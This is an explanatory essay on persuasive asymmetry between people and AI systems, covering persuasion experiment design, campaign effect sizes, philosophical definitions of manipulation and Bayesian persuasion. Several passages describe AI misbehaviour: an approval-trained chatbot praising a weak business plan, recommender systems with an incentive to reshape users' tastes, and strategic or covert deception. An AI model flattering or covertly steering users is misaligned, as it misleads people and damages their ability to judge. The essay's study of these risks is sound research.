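# Unequal persuasive power between people and AI systems, and its effects on what societies believe

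## How people influence one another's beliefs, and how researchers measure it

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, with or without good reasons. It includes both a doctor explaining a test result and a salesman hurrying a customer past the small print. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses, exploits or corrupts the listener's reasoning. People have always differed in how well they persuade, because they differ in skill, knowledge and how many listeners they can reach. Conversational AI systems now persuade people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which these systems changed political opinions more than expert human persuaders did. The effect of such a gap on a society depends partly on how its members form their beliefs.

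The AI systems discussed here are large language models. Developers build one by adjusting a very large mathematical network until it can predict well the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. They then shape how the model behaves through further training, called post-training, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A chatbot is a large language model set up so that people can converse with it.

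### Testimony and societal epistemics

Most of what anyone believes comes from other people. People know their own date of birth, the age of the Earth and the side effects of their medicine because somebody told them or wrote it down. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and they use the term for newspapers, textbooks, labels and gossip as well as for statements in court. They disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. David Hume held that the listener needs evidence that such speakers are usually right, while Thomas Reid held that people may trust by default until they have a reason to doubt. On either view, listeners rarely check the claim itself. Instead, they consider whether the speaker has the training, whether he gains from being believed, and whether other informed people agree with him. People use these checks because they take little effort, but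 a speaker who has learned to sound knowledgeable can pass them without knowing the subject.

Societal epistemics is how a society forms, checks, spreads and corrects its shared beliefs. Suppose most parents in a town come to believe that a new vaccine is safe, though none of them ran the trial. Researchers elsewhere gave the vaccine to some volunteers and a placebo to others and counted the illnesses in each group. A regulator's staff reviewed the data, and the health ministry published a recommendation. The town's doctors read it, or a summary of it. A nurse reassured one father, who told two other parents at the school gate. Each of these people relied on the one before, so the belief is only as reliable as the checking done early in the chain. It also depends on reports of problems reaching the people who need them. If doctors later see more fevers than expected, the regulator has to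 find out and tell the parents.

A false rumour about the vaccine can spread at the same school gate. Parents who hear it from forty neighbours may think it is well supported, even though all forty got it from the same article. Changing one person's mind is only the first step in changing what a town believes, since other people may repeat the new belief, contest it or ignore it. Nearly all experiments on persuasion measure that first step, the effect of one message or conversation on the person who receives it.

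### How a persuasion experiment works

The expert-persuader study used a typical design. Each participant, or persuadee, first rated agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, after which the participant rated the stance again. Another group had an "active control" conversation, a chat with a chatbot about a neutral topic with no attempt to persuade. The researchers reported the persuasive effect as the percentage-point difference in mean agreement between the persuaded group and the control group after the conversation.

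Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation they have. Without it, people who chose to talk to a persuader might already have been more open to changing their minds. The control group shows how much answers change without persuasion. People sometimes reconsider their answer when they read a question a second time, and those who gave an extreme rating tend to give a milder one. A control group that only waited would account for these changes, but not for the possibility that ten minutes of friendly typing put people in an agreeable mood. An active control conversation accounts for both.

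Studies differ in conditions that affect how well their results generalize. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the participants were paid online workers who could leave after two turns and keep their fee. They stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that the conversations interested them. But they had agreed to take part, unlike people who scroll past a political message on their phones.

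### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 residents rate the statement "The council should close the high street to cars", and researchers randomly assign 500 to each of two groups. Both groups start at a mean of 50. One group then talks to a persuader, while the control group chats about gardening. Afterwards, the mean is 56 in the persuader group and 51 in the control group. The control group rose by 1 point without any persuasion, so the effect is 56 − 51 = 5 percentage points.

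The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. If it is 25 points in each group, the effect is 5/25 = 0.2 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between studies with different scales. The spread also affects how far chance could have distorted the result. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of a typical chance error, is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 1.9 to 8.1 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 residents in each group, the interval would run from −4.8 to 14.8 points. Because that range includes zero, researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

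Adjusting for each resident's rating before the conversation makes the estimate more precise. Residents who begin in favour mostly end in favour, so much of the spread in final ratings existed before the conversation. If the first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the unexplained spread from 25 points to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. With the same number of participants, the interval narrows to between 3.1 and 6.9 points.

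Very different patterns can produce a mean shift of 5 points across 500 people. All 500 might move up by 5. Fifty might move up by 50 while the other 450 stay where they were. Or 300 might move up by 15 while 200, irritated by the argument, move down by 10. The difference would matter a great deal in a referendum. If everyone moves by 5, only residents who started just below the midpoint change sides, whereas a jump of 50 points can turn a firm opponent into a supporter. Researchers cannot identify the pattern from each person's two ratings, because answers vary anyway and nobody can observe how the same resident would have answered after the other conversation. They can compare subgroups they named in advance, or the whole spread of final answers in the two groups, but most studies report the mean.

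In election research, a percentage point often refers to a share of voters. A 5-point effect on vote share means that 5 more voters in every 100 choose the candidate, but a 5-point rise in mean agreement does not mean that 5 more people in every 100 agree. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives a conversion for votes. In an evenly split election, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote is 0.5, so one point of vote share equals 0.02 standard deviations. Five points equal 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect in the invented example.

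### Effects of advertisements, calls and canvassing

A claim that a persuader is unusually powerful needs a comparison. Political campaigns are a good one because they spend heavily on persuasion and some test it. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 survey experiments that US campaigns commissioned from the technology company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Some respondents watched a video that supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican, while others watched a public service film on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. All then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidates, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

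The average advertisement moved that rating by 2.3 points in the 2018 contests, all of which were below presidential level. In 2020, it moved the rating by 1.2 points in contests below presidential level and by 0.8 points in the presidential race. The archive is complete, so campaigns could not leave out the tests that failed. However, it covers only Democratic and left-leaning advertisements, and respondents answered immediately after watching. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects on voters who see the same videos at home.

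The advertisements also varied in strength, and it was common for one to be 50% more or 50% less persuasive than average. Hardly anything about their content predicted which ones would do well. The researchers compared features such as tone, messenger and use of facts in 39 sets of tests, and only one set showed a feature with a consistent, statistically significant link to persuasiveness across elections. That feature, how "pushy" the advertisement was, predicted how favourably viewers rated the candidates but not how they meant to vote.

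Field experiments, which randomise campaigning among voters in their ordinary lives, suggest that persuasion is harder. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier studies with nine of their own. In their own experiments, voters joined an online survey panel and answered dozens of questions on political, social and cultural matters. Canvassers later visited them with either a persuasive script or a placebo script, and the voters then received more surveys. Separating the surveys from the visit made people less likely to give the answer they thought the canvasser wanted. Across all the studies of personal contact within two months of a general election, doorstep visits and phone calls moved votes by an estimated 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier studies, which also covered mail and advertising, was that campaigning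 persuaded one voter in 800. Their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

Their explanation is that voters close to a general election have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and that most of them decide by party label. The pattern across elections fits this explanation. Campaigns on ballot measures, where the options have no party labels, moved votes by 3.23 points on average. Contact long before a general election often worked at first and then wore off. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 points, in a survey soon afterwards. By election day, the researchers could no longer detect an effect among the same voters. Timing may therefore explain part of the difference between the results of field experiments and survey experiments, since survey experiments usually question people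 immediately and outside a campaign. They also tend to ask about issues, on which opinions may change more easily than the choice between two candidates.

The measured effect of persuasion depends heavily on when researchers survey people, as a large experiment with phone calls shows. Nickerson's *Persuasion and Persistence* describes calls that volunteers for Barack Obama's re-election campaign made in January and February 2012, while the Republicans were still choosing their candidate. The campaign randomly assigned voters in 19 states to a call or a control group, and an independent call centre surveyed them two to five days after the attempted call. Among respondents with a preference between Obama and Mitt Romney, 48.1% of those assigned to a call favoured Obama, against 46.0% of the control group. That difference of 2.1 points understates the effect of a conversation, because only 38%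 of those assigned to a call had spoken to a volunteer. Adjusting for this, Nickerson estimated the effect on those reached at 5.3 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

Six to ten weeks later, the estimated effect was 5.0 points, about 80% of the original, but its standard error was 4.3, so taken alone it could be due to chance. At 12 to 16 weeks Nickerson detected no effect and concluded that the persuasion had faded. However, that estimate was −1.2 points with a standard error of 4.1, giving an interval from about −9 to 7, so a 5-point effect could have remained undetected. The experiment is good evidence that a volunteer's call can change stated preferences for some days, but much weaker evidence about how long the change lasts.

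The best evidence for lasting effects on real votes comes from France. In *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, Pons (2018) studied François Hollande's 2012 presidential campaign, in which Socialist volunteers knocked on five million doors. He randomised whole precincts, so he could measure the effect with official vote counts instead of surveys. According to *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the visits raised Hollande's vote share by 3.24 percentage points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. They also produced smaller gains for his party in the parliamentary elections a month later and in the European elections of 2014.

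These figures come from the 791 territories, out of 3,260, where canvassers kept to the assigned list of precincts. The precincts they visited were still chosen at random, so the comparison within those territories is sound. But local parties disciplined enough to follow a list may also have had better canvassers, so the result may not hold in the other territories. Across all 3,260 territories the study found no significant effect, but that result is hard to interpret because canvassers who ignored the list reduced the difference in canvassing between the two groups of precincts. Doorstep campaigning was also new in France, whereas American voters had known it for years.

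The largest study to find no effect was of online advertising. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. However, most of the presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, and fundraising appeals were the most common kind, so few were attempts to win over opponents.

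A null result of this size also does not rule out an effect that a campaign would pay for. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers calculated that an extra $1,000 of advertising yielded at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched candidates. Earlier research had estimated that $1,000 of television advertising yielded 6 votes.

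## What separates manipulation from persuasion

An average shift of 5 points in a persuasion experiment could come from giving participants facts they lacked or from playing on their fears, so researchers who want to tell these apart need a definition of manipulation. Most writers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, and coercion, such as a threat of violence, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. Charm, advertising and wearing a good suit to a job interview also fall between the two, and philosophers disagree about which of these count as manipulation.

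### Bypassing reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. In its strict form, this means changing what someone thinks or does without engaging their capacity to deliberate at all. Subliminal advertising would meet this condition if it worked as people imagine. But *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, exaggeration and nagging, and none of them bypasses deliberation completely. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about what to do, and guilt was one of the things she weighed.

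A looser condition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but this is too broad. Graphic pictures of the harm caused by smoking affect smokers emotionally and may give them no new information, yet few people would call the pictures manipulative. Philosophers can avoid this result by treating emotion as part of reason, but then they still have to explain which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which the definition was supposed to do.

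*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) examines a more careful version, on which manipulation must either bypass or subvert a person's capacities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against their own values, and act on the result. Subversion covers cases that bypassing alone would miss. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor does not want to use a scarce treatment on a dying patient of ninety who insists on having it. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive the treatment. Instead he tells her that 10% die, and she declines. The doctor says nothing false and does nothing to cloud her mind. But he knows that people judge the same odds differently when they hear them as deaths, and he uses this to get her to choose against her own aim of living as long as possible.

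In Gorin's strongest counterexample, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques firmly believes that life is worth living only if God exists, so James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques reasoned well from what he already believed, and James did not distort the arguments. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons or sound arguments.

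A defender could reply that Jacques was wrong to think a godless life worthless. On this view, our rational capacities exist to find the reasons we really have, and James kept Jacques from finding his. But then a persuader who argues from a listener's mistaken premise may count as a manipulator even if he shares the mistake. Massimo Renzo's recent account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, has a related difficulty. Renzo holds that manipulators use people's reasoning to stop them from responding properly to their reasons, but it is unclear whether he means the reasons people think they have or the ones they actually have.

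Gorin also describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters hear what they regard as a reason and draw their own conclusions from it. The problem seems to be how the politician chose his words, and inspecting the voters' reasoning would not reveal it.

### Hidden influence

A second approach defines manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. Secrecy matters because people cannot weigh or resist an influence they do not know about. This account fits the doctor's choice of statistic well. AI researchers still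 use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the system hides from them.

A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The parent notices the nagging and knows why the teenager is doing it. Peer pressure and guilt trips are often just as open. Some philosophers argue that the intention must be hidden, rather than the influence itself, but the teenager's intention is plain too. Either nagging is not manipulation, which departs from ordinary usage, or manipulation need not be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a good proxy because more of it will on average mean more manipulation, while warning that the proxy fails in some cases.

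### Leading someone away from an ideal

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulative action as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, or fall further short than they already do. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and direct attention to what is important in it.

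The standard of relevance lets Noggle explain how people can manipulate others with true statements. In one of his examples, Jill fears that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs, hoping that anxiety will make her give way. Her job really is at risk and her worry is reasonable, but neither is relevant to whose family they should visit. The standard also explains some open manipulation. A man who openly sulks because it is his partner's turn to choose the restaurant is trying to make his own preference count for more than it should under their agreement to take turns.

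Emotional blackmail is harder for Noggle to explain. Suppose a man says he will end a friendship unless his friend lends him money, and means it. The friend correctly believes the threat, fears a real loss and decides that the friendship is worth the money. None of his mental states falls short of its ideal, yet most people would say he was manipulated. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. That is plausible for a parent worn down by nagging, but less so for the friend, who may think that lending the money is the best thing he can do.

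Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as manipulation. If the influencer's own view decides, a fanatic who terrifies people about a danger he believes in is not manipulating them, but if the standard is objective, someone who passes on an honest mistake might be.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk thinks Noggle mistakes a side effect of manipulation for its aim. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulators do not set out to violate anyone's norms. A car dealer, for example, wants to sell cars, and he overexcites his customers only because excitement helps him do so. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk considers an influence manipulative when the influencer disregards whether his method reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the influencer wishes. The dealer may mention the car's good safety record, but only because that helps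 sell the car, and he would use flattery just as readily.

Klenk first called this carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan thoroughly. They do not care whether the target sees good reasons. His example is people who share fake news to show that they belong to a group. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, so deception describes them poorly, but they also did not choose the story to show anyone a reason.

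Klenk's condition fits Gorin's cases. James chose his arguments to gain the inheritance, and the politician chose Scripture to win votes. The condition fits less well with the example of wearing a suit to a job interview, which the Stanford Encyclopedia uses against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulation. The applicant wears the suit to make an impression, and it tells the interviewer almost nothing about how he works. By Klenk's condition he appears to be manipulating her, though hardly anyone would say so. One response is to accept that this is manipulation but deny that calling it so is a criticism, as Shlomo Cohen does for much of ordinary tact in a 2025 book. Cohen also argues that manipulation has typical features but no set of conditions that every case meets, and the chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that perhaps no definition will capture it.

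### Definitions made for AI systems

Testing a chatbot for manipulation is hard without firm criteria for what counts. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore break manipulation into four properties that researchers might measure separately: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are interested in systems that manipulate people even though their designers didn't intend it.

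An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the system's reward during training. Carroll and colleagues look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes. In the diagram for a recommender system, which picks the posts or videos a user sees, one arrow runs from the video to the user's tastes and another from those tastes to how much the user watches later. If the system is rewarded for total viewing, it has an incentive to change the user's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. It may not do so if it has had too little data or training to learn how. Manipulative behaviour does not strictly require an incentive either, since a system with random settings could in principle produce it by chance.

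The intent criterion is meant to distinguish influence that happens by chance from influence that follows a pattern. A system has intent in this sense if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition makes no claim about consciousness. One proposed test is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. Nobody has yet settled how much adaptation is enough to show intent.

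Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. By that definition, the parent in the phone example was coerced, which seems too strong.

Carroll and colleagues consider a definition of harm in which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. To apply this, researchers have to estimate how the person would have changed anyway and then decide which changes are bad. If a recommender system moves someone to the political left, observers will disagree about whether it did harm. Carroll and colleagues see problems with including any of the four properties in a definition of manipulation, and do not offer a final one.

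*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation in terms of what a system writes. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and does so in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decisions. Philosophers usually require an intention on the speaker's part, but these definitions replace that requirement with a likely effect.

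El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion can have a terrible outcome, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation causes process harm even when the outcome is good, because it interferes with the person's ability to decide. The researchers recommend that developers pay more attention to process, partly because outcomes vary between users. For example, advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

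They concede that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid medical evidence and shame a client about his body in the same session. They also rank six groups of persuasive mechanisms by the risk of harm to the process, though they say the ranking is "not an exact science". Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own grasp of reality, rank highest. Building rapport ranks in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to the listener's concerns does not damage anyone's judgement.

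### Four test cases

Suppose a campaign's chatbot announces that it will argue for a new tax, then gives only facts that support the tax, all of them true. A second system makes forty factual claims in a ten-minute conversation, more than anyone could check in that time. A third has no intentions, but its developers trained it on users' approval. Users tend to like agreement, so it tells a man that his weak business plan is excellent. A fourth, a warm companion chatbot, has a user who wrongly thinks her blood pressure tablets are useless. It tells her that a woman as perceptive as she is will see that they work, and she comes to believe, correctly, that they do.

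The table applies each account's conditions to these cases.

| Account | Declared advocate | Forty claims | Approval-trained system | Flattering companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bypassing of reason | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation, since the aim is open | Probably not, since the claims are in plain view | Hidden, but nobody intends it | Manipulation if she misses what the praise is for |
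| Noggle | Manipulation if the campaign omits facts it considers relevant | Manipulation if irrelevant claims crowd out relevant ones | Not manipulation, since nobody attempts it | Manipulation |
| Klenk | Depends on why the campaign chose those facts | Manipulation if the operator chose volume only because it works | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Carroll and colleagues | Persuasion, if the user accepts it | Little covertness | Incentive and covertness, with intent uncertain | Possibly covert, but she is better off |
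| El-Sayed and colleagues | Manipulation if the omissions distort her decision | Manipulation if she cannot follow or assess the claims | Manipulation if it degrades his decision | Manipulation, with harm to the process only |

The accounts disagree about an advocate who declares an aim, because the declaration doesn't reveal which facts are missing. Noggle counts the intentional omission of relevant information as manipulation, and his example is a charity appeal that does not mention how much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. However, donors expect candour from a charity, while a person who has agreed to hear one side of a case can look for the other. Still, true facts can mislead someone who knows the speaker's purpose. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane tells her about real, recent crashes. She may see what he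 is doing and still overestimate the danger. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the selective use of facts as their example of a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. The declaration probably helps listeners most when they have the time and the means to find the other side.

The forty claims cause a different problem. If each is true and relevant, nothing is hidden, and Noggle's objection to flooding people with irrelevant information does not apply. But a listener who cannot check the claims has to accept or reject them on some other basis, such as how many there are or how confident they sound. El-Sayed and colleagues write that arguing in a language or technical vocabulary the audience cannot understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. They were writing about intelligibility,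 but speed can prevent a listener from evaluating an argument in much the same way. An encyclopedia article may also contain forty claims, but its readers can return to it later, and other people have had the chance to correct it. A system that gave its sources and let the user stop to check them would be closer to the encyclopedia.

The companion has led its user to the truth, so it is not manipulative on any account that requires a bad outcome. That seems a mistake. Flattery would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion, so she is no better at telling good medical advice from bad, and she has no answer when a neighbour tells her that the tablets are poison. The other accounts place the fault in the process. For Noggle, the companion encourages unwarranted pride and lets it influence a medical question to which it is irrelevant. For Klenk, the praise was never a reason to trust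 the tablets. Warmth is not manipulative in itself. A patient may listen more carefully to sound evidence from a doctor she likes, and El-Sayed and colleagues rate rapport as a middling risk because it can serve honest and dishonest arguments equally well.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The approval-trained system is the hardest case to classify. Its developers wanted useful answers and used approval as a stand-in for usefulness. Carroll and colleagues note that this training gives the system an incentive to win approval by any available means, including an authoritative tone that makes wrong answers look right. So the system tells the man with the business plan that his plan is excellent, and it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated him.

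Even among people, manipulation probably does not require a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Marcia Baron's argument that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants and to be reckless about how. It also describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to. Small children can be manipulative before they can form elaborate plans. But Joan and the children do want something from other people, and many philosophers doubt that a language model wants anything.

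If manipulation requires intention and AI systems have none, they cannot manipulate. They may not be able to persuade either, because persuasion is usually defined as an intentional act, as McKenna notes in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper mainly about the risk that a few powerful actors could dominate public argument. He proposes treating AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, and looking for the intention in whoever deploys it. This works well for the declared advocate, because the campaign chose the message and wanted people to believe it, but badly for the business plan, because the developers had no view about the plan and would have preferred an honest answer.

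Philosophers have suggested several ways to explain how a technology without a mind could manipulate people. Some say that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". Others blame designers for not taking enough care to prevent it, a fault similar to the recklessness Baron describes. Klenk's account offers a more direct answer, since even a system without a mind can operate without regard for whether it reveals reasons. Training that rewards approval regardless of how the system gets it produces such a system.

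The choice has legal consequences. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 version of the European Union's AI Act that would ban "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whose aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. If a purpose requires something like a human mind, a system trained to win approval might escape the ban however much harm it caused. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "purposefully" as the functional intent Carroll and colleagues describe, so regulators would look for a systematic pattern of manipulation.

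Researchers can look for such a pattern without deciding whether the system has a mind. Jones and Bergen use the term strategic deception for a system that gives true answers when its instructions or incentives favour them, but misleading ones when those are rewarded more. To test the system that praised the business plan, researchers could submit the same plan several times, sometimes from a user who loves it and sometimes from one who thinks it will fail. If the verdict follows the user's opinion each time, the praise was not a random error, but its cause would still be uncertain. The system might be copying flattery from its training text, repeating what earned it rewards, or following an instruction that the user never saw. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and if the system was following a hidden instruction, a person may have intended the flattery.

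A definition of manipulation that requires intention leaves out too much to explain what a society comes to believe. The man with the bad plan is equally misled whether or not anybody meant to mislead him, and if a million people receive the same kind of answer, the errors add up in the same way. Intention matters more for assigning blame, although Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for unsafe systems regardless of intent. Functional intent also helps predict what a system will do next. If a developer stops a system from praising bad plans outright, one that did so through random error has no tendency to find a substitute, but one that has learned to seek approval may start to praise the man's courage.

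## Persuasive power as a relation between unequal parties

How much a persuader can achieve, whether honestly or by manipulation, also depends on the listener. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to accept a higher rent. He has an agent who negotiates every day, a file on what the tenant earns, and the rents of two hundred similar flats, and he can mention only the highest. He will still have trouble persuading her if she can look up those rents, argue back and move elsewhere. If she has two days to sign and nowhere else to go, he will need little help from the agent to persuade her.

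Persuasive capacity is a party's ability to change other people's beliefs. It consists of skill at argument, knowledge of the listener, control over which evidence the listener sees, how many messages the party can send, and how many people it can reach. Persuasive asymmetry is a gap between one party's persuasive capacity and the other party's ability to check claims, answer them or leave. A salesman can therefore have a large advantage over one customer and none over the next. The gap can also widen even if the persuader doesn't improve, as when a local newspaper closes and residents lose their main way of checking what the council tells them.

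### Multiplying skill by reach

A simple product gives a rough estimate of a persuader's total effect:

people reached × exposures per person × shift per exposure × share of the shift that persists

If the shift is measured in extra supporters per hundred listeners, the result is a number of people. Listeners can defend themselves by leaving, which reduces the reach and the number of exposures, or by checking claims or answering back, which reduces the shift or makes it wear off sooner.

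Suppose a gifted campaigner talks to 1,000 voters in a year and wins over 10 in every 100. A chatbot wins over only 5 in every 100, but it talks to a million. Each voter has one conversation, and 40% of the change lasts. The campaigner gains 1,000 × 1 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 40 lasting supporters, and the chatbot gains 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20,000. The chatbot gains 500 times as many because it is half as persuasive but reaches 1,000 times as many voters. Even if it were only 1% as effective in ordinary life as this assumes, it would gain 200 supporters to the campaigner's 40. People do differ in persuasive skill, as the next section reports, but the campaigner could not catch up by improving. Nobody has time for a million conversations, and permanently converting every listener would still gain the campaigner only 1,000 supporters.

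Skill matters far more when the audience is small. A lobbyist who needs one minister's signature gains nothing from being able to reach a million people. Multiplying skill by reach also ignores that a second exposure usually adds less than the first, that some of the people a campaign reaches already agree with it, that opponents are campaigning too, and that some listeners pass the belief on to others.

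Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made a calculation of this kind with real figures in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They start from the observation that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive. Each raised the share of respondents who thought undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later, so roughly 40% of it persisted.

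The video and the chatbot differed much more in reach. YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable advertisements would reach 42 million people. A chatbot reaches only people who agree to talk to it. The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by advertisement. However, they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in ordinary life while the advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from twelve experts. They chose the 1% figure to be cautious. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, so which method is cheaper depends on how much of its effect each keeps in ordinary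 life, which the study did not measure.

### How a persuader can steer a rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that controlling the evidence gives a persuader power even over a perfectly rational listener. Such a listener starts with a probability, called the prior, and revises it by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, following Bayes' rule.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which questions to ask experts, but the law requires him to report the results in full. The judge knows how he designed the investigation.

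Imagine 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty and 70 innocent. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A perfect investigation would identify the 30 guilty defendants, and she would convict 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a test that is imprecise in a useful way. It gives a positive result for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction x of the innocent ones. After a positive result, the probability of guilt is

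30 / (30 + 70x)

This is at least 0.5 as long as 70x is no more than 30, so the prosecutor's best choice is x = 3/7. His test then comes out positive for 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge correctly works out that a defendant who tests positive is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the model assumes that she convicts at even odds. If she required slightly better odds, the prosecutor would design the test to come out positive for 29 innocent people instead. She therefore convicts 60% of the defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

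The judge has only the test the prosecutor chose, and it does not make her more accurate. Without it she would have acquitted 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent people, so she reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100 either way. The prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation, even though he has not lied or hidden a result and the judge has made no mistake in reasoning.

Bayes' rule limits what the prosecutor can do. Averaged over all cases, the judge's probability of guilt must equal her prior of 0.3. Here it is 0.5 in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit, so a persuader can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior. The prosecutor benefits because a verdict depends on a threshold. He raises the probability of guilt just to the threshold in as many cases as possible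 and lets it fall to zero in the rest, which loses him no convictions because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, no choice of test would raise the average fine. Votes and purchases also depend on thresholds, since a voter who is 51% convinced casts the same vote as one who is certain.

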